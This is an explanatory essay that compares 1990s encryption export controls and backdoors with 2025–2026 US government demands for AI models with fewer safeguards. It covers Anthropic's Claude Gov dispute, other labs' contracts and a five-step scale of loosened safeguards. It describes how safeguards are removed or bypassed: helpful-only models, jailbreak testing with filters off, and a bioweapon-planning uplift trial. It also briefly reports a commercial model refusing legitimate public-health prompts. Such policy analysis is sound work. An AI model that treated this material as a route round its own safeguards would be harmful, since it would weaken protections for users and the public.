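# Lessons from cryptography policy for state demands for unrestricted AI models

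## What is an unrestricted model variant, and why compare it with encryption?

An unrestricted variant of an AI model is a separate version that lacks most or all of the technical safeguards, either because the developer removed them or because it never added them. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop a model from doing what the developer considers harmful. Since 2025 governments, above all the US government, have pressed AI companies to drop these safeguards for state users, and some agencies now receive models with fewer of them. Starting in the 1970s, states made similar demands about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can unscramble them. They wanted weaker versions for export, copies of keys for the police and, in some cases, hidden ways to get in. Companies and agencies built several of these weakened systems, and researchers have since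 documented what happened to them. Whether that history applies to AI depends first on what a government means by a model "without restrictions", because the phrase covers several different things.

### Weights and the three layers of safeguard

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and a program then uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model as often as they like, without help from the company that made it and without telling anyone.

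The clearest public account of the safeguards on such a model comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and neither side disputed the description. The first is training. Anthropic uses alignment techniques to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, and as a result Claude declines some requests. The second is separate software that monitors the model while it runs, looks for activity Anthropic considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. The third is a usage policy, under which customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

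OpenAI builds its protection in much the same way. *Path to Astra* (2026), its post about GPT-6 Astra, describes trained refusals, then classifiers (programs that score a conversation for signs of misuse), then detection after the fact. OpenAI also tests the layers separately. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its testers switched off the production safeguards and attacked the model with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) to measure the training alone.

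The layers also sit in different places. Training changes the model's weights, filters run as separate software on a server, and a usage policy is only a document. Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* similarly distinguishes limits held in the weights from limits applied in use. A thief who copied the weights of an ordinary commercial model would therefore get the trained refusals but not the filters or the usage policy. It is less clear how long those refusals would last in the thief's hands. If the model had never learned to refuse, the thief would get no safeguards.

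Claude Gov is the family of models that Anthropic makes for national security users, and the Department of War has used it since March 2025. Of the three layers, only the training still affects what Claude Gov does, and Anthropic has tailored that too. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

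### Five steps of access

Press reports use "unrestricted" for arrangements that have little in common technically. These arrangements are easier to compare when ranked by which layers are loosened or removed for the government.

| Step | What the government gets | Training | Run-time filters | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wider contract permission | unchanged | unchanged | loosened, often to "any lawful use" |
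| 2 | A model tuned to refuse less | loosened | may stay | may stay |
| 3 | Filters changed on request | unchanged | loosened when the government asks | may stay |
| 4 | A version without safeguards, lent for testing | reduced or absent | reduced or absent | a testing agreement takes its place |
| 5 | A version without safeguards, held by the state | absent | absent | the state's own rules take its place |

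Only steps 4 and 5 involve an unrestricted variant in the strict sense. A contract can combine several steps, as the one for Claude Gov does.

"Any lawful use" (step 1) is a contract term that lets a government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy forbids it. A vendor can agree to it without changing the technology. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford, OpenAI accepted such a term from the Pentagon but reportedly kept the model on cloud servers and placed its own security-cleared engineers inside the department. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check how much protection those terms provide.

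The clearest sign of step 2 is an episode from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court attributed the refusals to the agency not having the version tailored for government. Anthropic then worked with its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. An agency that studies dangerous diseases would understandably want a model that refuses less, but nothing in the episode required one that never refuses.

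The evidence for step 3 is second-hand. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Axios does not explain what the settings control. Companies also relax filters on their own initiative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, which is for the public, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. This is the same mechanism as in step 3, except that the company decides who gets which product.

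Developers routinely lend models for testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that examines new models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Its parent agency, NIST, wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but did not say how many of the evaluations involved one. The agreements provide for testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part, so access to such models extends beyond the developer and CAISI.

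So far, step 5 has been threatened, but no handover is publicly known. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* cites a Defense Department official who told Axios that the government might force Anthropic to adapt its model "without any safeguards". The file at step 5 could be the same as the one at step 4, but the steps differ in who keeps it, for how long and for what purpose.

### Why laboratories make models that do not refuse

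Laboratories already make unrestricted variants for their own use. These "helpful-only" models are trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Laboratories make them mainly to measure what a model can do. If a fully trained model refuses to plan a crime, the tester can't tell from the refusal whether it could have planned one.

Anthropic encountered this problem when it tested Claude Opus 5 on running a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained model kept refusing. The helpful-only version attempted the task but fell well short of being able to run an operation by itself. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, however, scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, though the company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets.

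*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers need to test models before adding safeguards. Attackers can get around safeguards, so a developer needs to estimate how much harm they could do with unrestricted access. The paper acknowledges that this estimate only approximates the worst case, since testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do.

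Some of these tests involve people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Anthropic would have learned little from the comparison if safeguards had blocked the model's answers. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it reviewed.

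The laboratories use these terms loosely. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in its summary and, ten pages later, as having none. In the company's tests, however, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A helpful-only model would not do that, so "no safeguards" must mean no added filters in this case.

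A government that asks for a model without safeguards may be asking for something a laboratory already has. Anthropic lets outside testers try versions of its models without harmlessness training. Any argument against keeping such models at all applies to the laboratories' own copies as well as to any state's.

### Encryption, keys and backdoors

Encryption uses a secret value, called a key, to turn a readable message into text that looks like nonsense to anyone without the right key. For much of the twentieth century, advanced encryption belonged almost exclusively to governments, armies and intelligence services, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the American disputes over encryption. That changed in 1976, when the researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked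 keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the private key can unscramble it, so two people who have never met can write to each other in secret.

The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits (ones and zeros). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tries a billion keys a second would test them all in about 18 minutes. The same computer would need about 10^22 years to test every 128-bit key. (Public-key systems need longer keys for the same strength because attackers have faster methods than trying every key.) A government that caps key length therefore limits how much computing power it takes to read a message, and anyone with that much computing power can read it.

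A backdoor is a hidden means of bypassing a system's protection or controlling it. In the encryption disputes, the word usually means a way in for the state. In the Anthropic case, the alleged way in was for the company. The government assessed Anthropic as a security risk on the premise that it had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access.

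### The encryption disputes, 1976 to 2026

Kehl and her co-authors wrote for the Open Technology Institute, which supported strong encryption. Their conclusions are partisan, but their chronology is a convenient guide to the years before 2015.

- 1976: Diffie and Hellman publish their paper. By the end of the decade US officials are discussing what to do about private encryption.
- Until 1996: the United States classes encryption tools as munitions and limits the key length of exports. Many companies sell weaker versions abroad.
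- 1993: the White House proposes the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would hold in copy. Within three years the plan is effectively dead.
- 1996 to 1999: the Clinton administration loosens the export rules in stages, and in September 1999 lifts nearly all limits on retail products.
- 2013: Edward Snowden's disclosures expose mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), along with its efforts to undermine internet security.
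- 2014: Apple and then Google announce that their phones will encrypt data by default. James Comey, director of the FBI, asks Congress to require a way in.
- 2016: the FBI obtains a court order for Apple to build software that would bypass the protection on a killer's iPhone. Apple refuses, and the FBI buys a tool elsewhere and drops the case, as National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026) recounts.
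- 2025: Apple withdraws its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after a secret government notice. In the autumn the press reports a second, narrower demand that covers British users only.
- 2026: Apple goes to a tribunal to challenge the narrower demand, according to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), confirms that the government has served Apple with a notice. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a full hearing will follow in the first half of 2027.

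### Why people make the comparison

States make nearly the same argument about AI models as about encryption. After the November ruling, a British government spokesperson said that decisions on public safety must be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". In February, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, had told Anthropic that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Both positions have force, because a company has no democratic mandate and a judge can already authorise a search of a suspect's home.

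Critics respond by citing the history of encryption policy. Galligan equates removing a model's guardrails with building an encryption backdoor, and treats "all lawful purposes" as a repeat of the old promise of "lawful access". The National Law Review article argues more carefully that changing the safety design for one powerful user creates weaknesses that affect every user. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* compares a US order of June 2026, which used export controls against Anthropic's models, to the years when officials classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann over his email encryption program. This comparison concerns keeping a capability from foreigners and has little to do with removing safeguards.

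The National Law Review's principle fits the Clipper chip well, because the same chip would have been in telephones across the country, but it fits a separate model variant less well. When a vetted laboratory gets Mythos 5.1, the public's Fable 5.1 keeps its filters, and its users are as protected as before. A variant can do harm outside its intended use only if somebody steals or leaks the file, or somebody with permission misuses it. The history of encryption provides evidence on whether weaknesses made for one party stayed with that party, and how long they outlived the reason for making them. The question is whether that evidence counts against making and keeping unrestricted variants, and if so, at which of the five steps.

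## What have governments asked AI companies to change?

Almost all of the public record of these requests comes from the United States, and most of it is about contracts. Since 2025, the US government has repeatedly told AI companies to stop forbidding certain uses of their models. It has asked much less often for models that behave differently, although officials have used words like "unrestricted" for both kinds of request.

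### Claude Gov before the dispute

The earliest documented change was to a model, and it caused no dispute. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced models that the company had built from its government customers' feedback. One listed improvement was that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This is probably because intelligence analysts routinely handle classified documents, whereas one that a member of the public pastes into a chatbot may well be a leak. Anthropic said that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as its other models.

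That puts Claude Gov at step 2 of the scale. It also has a looser usage policy and a monitor that cannot block anything. The later dispute was about the two uses the policy still barred: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

For a long time, the Department of War did not treat these two bans as a danger. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while the bans were in force. In July 2025, the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, Anthropic made a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

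### "Any lawful use"

The dispute began in autumn 2025 with GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the department's three million staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic it had to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept the two bans.

The Department of War (2026) then made this step 1 demand general in its memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also told officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on 8 July.

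One passage of the memorandum does address how models are trained. Hegseth forbade models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks to measure a model's objectivity. But he was targeting political slant, and a model that passes a test of political neutrality can still refuse to help with a weapon. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That statement shows he was willing to accept models that sometimes misbehave, but it is not a request to remove safeguards.

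Hegseth also ordered that the newest models be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing vendors. The deadline discourages separate military versions because it leaves developers little time to build and test them. The quickest way to comply is to supply the commercial model under a looser contract.

### The talks and the deadline

Between 4 December and 4 March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, argued over the two bans by email and traded draft wording. Amodei defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI changes what a government can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He repeatedly offered to help the department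 move to another vendor if it preferred one.

The argument about weapons concerns the quality of a product, which a military buyer can test. The argument about surveillance is harder to settle because it concerns the law itself. If an agency may lawfully buy or collect scattered information about people, and a model can assemble it into a file on everyone, "any lawful use" permits something that no legislature ever considered. The department can reasonably reply that Congress, rather than a supplier, should close such a gap, though Anthropic's position makes most sense if one expects Congress to act slowly.

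The two sides met in person on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused two days after the meeting. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access it wanted.

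At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He wrote that his department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". The restrictions at issue in the talks were two sentences in a usage policy, although out of context his wording sounds like a demand for a model with no safeguards.

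The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies dropped Claude within days, but negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after the date on the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on 9 March, and courts have since disagreed about whether the government's measures were legal. The government still wanted the technology, and by April White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos, the company's new model. The press reported that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

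### The government's reasons

Officials gave two main reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that no private company should hold a veto over lawful military operations. Hegseth said Anthropic's aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael complained that the company wanted terms stricter than the law and an "approval role" in operations.

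Michael later explained what he meant by the approval role. He declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. The court found little support for either complaint. The call was part of an offer to relax the bans, and Amodei had assured the department, before it took any measures, that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The principle does not depend on these episodes, however, because a commander who must call a supplier in the middle of an attack has a problem even if the supplier always agrees.

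The second reason is fear of hidden vendor control. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. The department would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

This was wrong about Claude Gov, because Anthropic has no access to the model after delivery. A deployed model does not change by itself either. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it.

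In the lawsuit, the government argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". This argument is stronger because it doesn't require Anthropic to have access after delivery. A developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, and testers can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But this is true of every vendor, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. An unrestricted variant wouldn't help, because the same company would train it and could hide the same things in it. Someone who fears hidden control needs better testing or a model from a developer they trust.

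### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The contract, excerpted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allows use "for all lawful purposes" and reflects three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

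The contract ties these red lines closely to existing law. For example, it bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", which adds little to what the law already forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen it. On 2 March the two sides added a clearer ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, which also covers personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

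OpenAI relies more on technical control than on the wording. It supplies the models only through the cloud and runs the filters itself. It does not install models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. The company also wrote that it is not providing "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained models" and is unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. This is only step 1 on the five-step scale.

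OpenAI claimed that its approach protects better than that of other laboratories, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's Claude Gov fits that description. Amodei disputed OpenAI's claim in a staff memo published by The Information, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Outsiders can't tell from contract excerpts who is right, because that depends on what the filters catch in classified work.

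The government denounced Anthropic for control over its model that the company did not have, and on the same day reached a deal with OpenAI, which runs the filters on its own deployment and can update them. OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had accepted the words "all lawful purposes". That seems to have mattered more than who held the technical controls.

Google went further than OpenAI. A source confirmed to Axios that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Gemini model, including in classified settings. If The Information is also right about the adjustable safety settings, the agreement combines steps 1 and 3. Google says it remains committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language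 with no legal restrictions".

Much less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) mentions a plan to put its model Grok on classified and unclassified networks. If officials carried out Hegseth's January order, any contract for Grok should have included "any lawful use" wording by July. That would place xAI at least at step 1, but it is unclear whether the company also changed its filters or its model.

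By May the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). With that many suppliers, the government has less need to force any one of them to comply.

### The clause for civilian agencies

Of these documents, a draft from the civilian side of government came closest to banning refusals. In March 2026, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The clause would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although this rule would not require "retraining of the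 model or alteration of model weights".

The exception limits what the draft clause would have required of vendors. The clause would have overridden a usage policy that forbade an agency's request. If a filter enforcing that policy blocked the request, the vendor would have had to change the filter, which it can do without changing the model's weights. But if the model refused because of its training, the vendor would not have had to retrain it. The draft therefore belongs at steps 1 and 3, but not step 2. It was also muddled, because trained refusals usually express a company's policies too. The clause would have forbidden such refusals without requiring retraining, the surest way to end them.

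Elsewhere in the same draft, GSA treated safeguards as valuable. Vendors had to warn the government within seven days if they found that a change to the service "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in a way that affected lawful use. The draft also gave the government ownership of any model that a vendor fine-tuned specially for it, and required the vendor to delete its own copies when the contract ended. If an agency had ordered a model that refused less, the agency would have owned that model, but the clause did not oblige any vendor to accept such an order.

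Industry objected strongly, and GSA narrowed its demands. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the revision of 17 June dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work described in each contract and the "commercially available features" needed for it, which suggests that GSA was not asking for special versions.

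GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing rules that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is still to come. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists many late changes but does not mention a return of the ban on refusals. Under the clause, the government may suspend a model at any time and test it for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to train and configure their models for accuracy and objectivity.

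The final clause still gives an agency some leverage. It overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the shorter text but said it leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to force a vendor to comply (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The official would have to base the demand on accuracy and bias, because the text no longer gives the government a general right to an answer.

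### The presidential memorandum and the export order

On 5 June Trump responded to the fear of vendor control with a policy for every national security agency. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although an agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads answerable for keeping the use of AI within the law. This supports the other part of the argument against a private veto, which is that the officials who carry the responsibility should make the decisions.

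This demand concerns control after delivery. Claude Gov already met most of it, because Anthropic could not interfere with the model once it was deployed. OpenAI's February terms fit less well, because a company that runs the filters can block requests and, by updating the filters, change how the whole system behaves. Read literally, the memorandum requires agencies to rule out that ability or make it subject to their approval, which would push such a contract towards step 3.

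It is less clear whether a usage policy counts as a way to "prevent use". In its introduction to comments by Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the memorandum as requiring an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. The memorandum's text is vaguer and leaves the agencies to decide.

Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the NSA, distinguishes between who controls a deployed system in the Anthropic dispute and what that system may lawfully do. In his view, the memorandum gives the government control but leaves open who decides what "lawful" covers. He wants Congress to decide. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to hold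 itself to account. His doubt applies equally to "any lawful use", because such a term protects the public only as well as the law does, and only if officials interpret the law honestly.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, was harsher, complaining in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum's public text does not tell any company to remove a technical safeguard, although the headline suggests a technical change. But the text does require systems to be "steerable", which it defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. An agency that wanted a model tuned to refuse less could cite that passage.

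The export order on Anthropic's models, also from June, restricted other people's access, so it doesn't belong on a scale of what the government itself receives. It does show that the government could regard the models as too powerful to circulate freely while demanding fewer limits on its own use. The two positions are consistent if officials trust themselves, but not others, with the models.

### Permission or a different model?

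| Demand or agreement | Step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, 2025 | 2, with a looser policy and no blocking filter | the model and the permission |
| Department of War memorandum, January 2026 | 1 | permission |
| Ultimatum to Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 | permission |
| OpenAI's agreement, February 2026 | 1 | permission |
| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 (ban dropped in June) | 1 and 3 | permission and filters |
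| Google's agreement, 2026, as reported | 1 and 3 | permission and filters |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | none directly; may push towards 3 | control after delivery |
| Export order, June 2026 | off the scale | other people's access |

The demands that caused public fights were mainly about permission to use the models. Changes to the technology attracted less attention. Anthropic gave agencies a model that refuses less in response to the needs they described, and Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters as part of a wider deal. None of these documents contains a request for a standing version of a model without safety training.

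The closest thing to a request for an unrestricted model is a defence official's remark to Axios that the government might make Anthropic adapt its model "without any safeguards". Yet in the undisputed account of the February meeting, Hegseth threatened only to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the usage restrictions. The official may have been describing the same threat loosely. OpenAI has insisted that it is not supplying "guardrails off" models, which suggests that people were discussing the idea, though the company did not write that anyone had asked for such a model.

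The public documents cannot rule out a secret request. Hegseth's January memorandum has a classified annex, and Trump ordered that one be produced for NSPM-11 within 90 days. NSPM-11 also allows agencies to customise commercial or open-source models themselves, or to build their own, when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. An agency that wanted an unrestricted variant might not need to ask a company for it.

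## What happened to the weaker encryption made for export?

For most of the 1990s, the US government would not let American software companies export strong encryption, so they sold a strong version of their products at home and a weak version abroad. This is the closest precedent for keeping two versions of one product to satisfy a state. Officials then wanted foreigners to have the weaker encryption, whereas in the AI disputes an agency that asks for an unrestricted model wants it for itself. The weak encryption persisted for decades after the rules ended and later endangered people, some of whom had never chosen to use it.

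### Encryption under weapons rules

Until 1996 the State Department licensed exports of encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which also covered weapons. Officials decided mainly by key length. In 1994, according to Kehl and colleagues, they counted anything above 40 bits as strong and refused most applications to export it, but were more lenient with products that protected financial information. The rules applied to encryption tools rather than messages, so an American could send an encrypted email to Paris but not the program needed to read it.

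Web encryption had a second limit because it works in two stages. The browser and the server first use a public-key method to agree on a temporary key, then scramble the data with a faster cipher that uses that key. Export-grade connections could use a public key of at most 512 bits and a temporary key of at most 40 bits.

Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, offered a US edition with 128-bit encryption and an international edition limited to 40 bits. It also designed SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), the protocol that protected web connections, and built the export limit into it. *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel et al., 2016) explains that the second version of SSL had an export mode in which the two computers made a longer key but sent all except 40 bits of it unencrypted. Servers with customers in several countries needed to accept both strengths, so American software included the weak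 mode alongside the strong one. This later caused most of the web security problems that came from export encryption.

Apple, Microsoft and Lotus also made separate foreign versions, some with weak encryption and some with none. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one to everybody, including Americans.

The rules also affected people who sold nothing. Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, his email encryption program. It reached users abroad, although people had uploaded it only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated him for three years over this possible illegal export but never charged him. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a printed book containing encryption source code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Someone abroad could have typed in the code from the book. Karn and others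 challenged the rules in court on free-speech grounds.

The government loosened its export rules in steps. An executive order of November 1996 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies still needed a licence, and officials tied approval of stronger products to plans for giving the state access to keys. In September 1998 they dropped that condition for 56-bit products and let companies export them without a licence. The regulations of January 2000 allowed the export of retail products of any key length and of published source code, but kept limits on sales to sanctioned countries and foreign governments.

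### What 40 bits protected against

Trying every *n*-bit key at *r* keys a second takes 2^*n*/*r* seconds, and on average the right key is found halfway through. The table assumes a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
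| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

A billion keys a second is a modest rate today. In 2016, Aviram and colleagues reached 515 million keys a second on a $400 graphics card. At that rate, one card would search all the 40-bit keys in about 36 minutes, and a thousand cards, costing $400,000, would search all the 56-bit keys in about 39 hours.

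That kind of computing power was much scarcer in the early 1990s, and officials set the limit so that exported encryption would stop a casual eavesdropper but not an intelligence agency. Each doubling of computer speed cancels one bit of key length, but the rule kept the key length fixed. The agencies' advantage over everyone else therefore shrank every year, and by the late 1990s people had publicly cracked export-grade encryption several times.

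Public keys of 512 bits also became easier to break over time. To break RSA, the most common public-key method, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give the public number. Researchers first did this for a 512-bit number in 1999. By 2015 it took a few hours on rented computers.

### Did the controls delay strong encryption abroad?

Academics had been publishing the mathematics of encryption since the 1970s, so officials could not keep it secret. They could still hope to delay the spread of strong encryption in ordinary software abroad, and so keep foreign messages readable for longer.

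Opponents of the controls pointed to foreign suppliers. In June 1999 the Cyberspace Policy Institute at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. It judged the average quality of these products comparable to that of American ones. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) explains that foreign firms could build their own versions of American designs because the United States restricted products but not published ideas. One such design was the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the US government had made public in the 1970s.

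The survey shows that a determined buyer outside the United States could find strong encryption, but not how many people used it. Alan Davidson, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology who opposed the controls, told Congress that criminals and rogue governments had access to the strongest encryption while law-abiding people abroad still lacked it in mass-market products. He was criticizing the controls, but his second point implies that they were working on the mass market.

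The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption in everyday software by several years, but did little to stop anyone who went looking for it. The value of that delay depends on how much useful intelligence came from people who did not look, which the agencies have kept secret. This left outsiders badly placed to judge the effect of the controls, including the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank that concluded in 1998 that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security".

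The same institute projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The estimate was uncertain, and nobody could check it because the government lifted most of the controls within two years. There is less doubt that the controls did economic harm. In a 1996 report, the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that some companies feared lasting damage from missing the early market. Foley adds that American companies had little incentive to develop strong products they could not sell abroad, which also reduced the choice for customers at home.

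### FREAK: a key the browser never asked for

A secure connection begins with a handshake, in which the browser sends the server a list of the ciphers it supports and the server picks one. SSL became TLS (Transport Layer Security) in 1999, and *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) shows that the first TLS standard still contained export ciphers. A year later, the rules that had required them were gone. Later versions of the standard dropped the ciphers, but many servers kept accepting them so that old browsers could still connect.

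A downgrade attack exploits leftover support for weak ciphers. An attacker who controls part of the network between two computers, such as a Wi-Fi router, alters the handshake so that the computers use a weak cipher even though both support a strong one.

Researchers published the first of these attacks on export ciphers, FREAK, in March 2015. When a browser asked for ordinary RSA, an attacker changed the request in transit so that the server replied with a 512-bit export key. The browser should have rejected a key it had not asked for, but bugs in several widely used encryption libraries made it accept the key. An attacker who had already factored the key could then read and alter the traffic.

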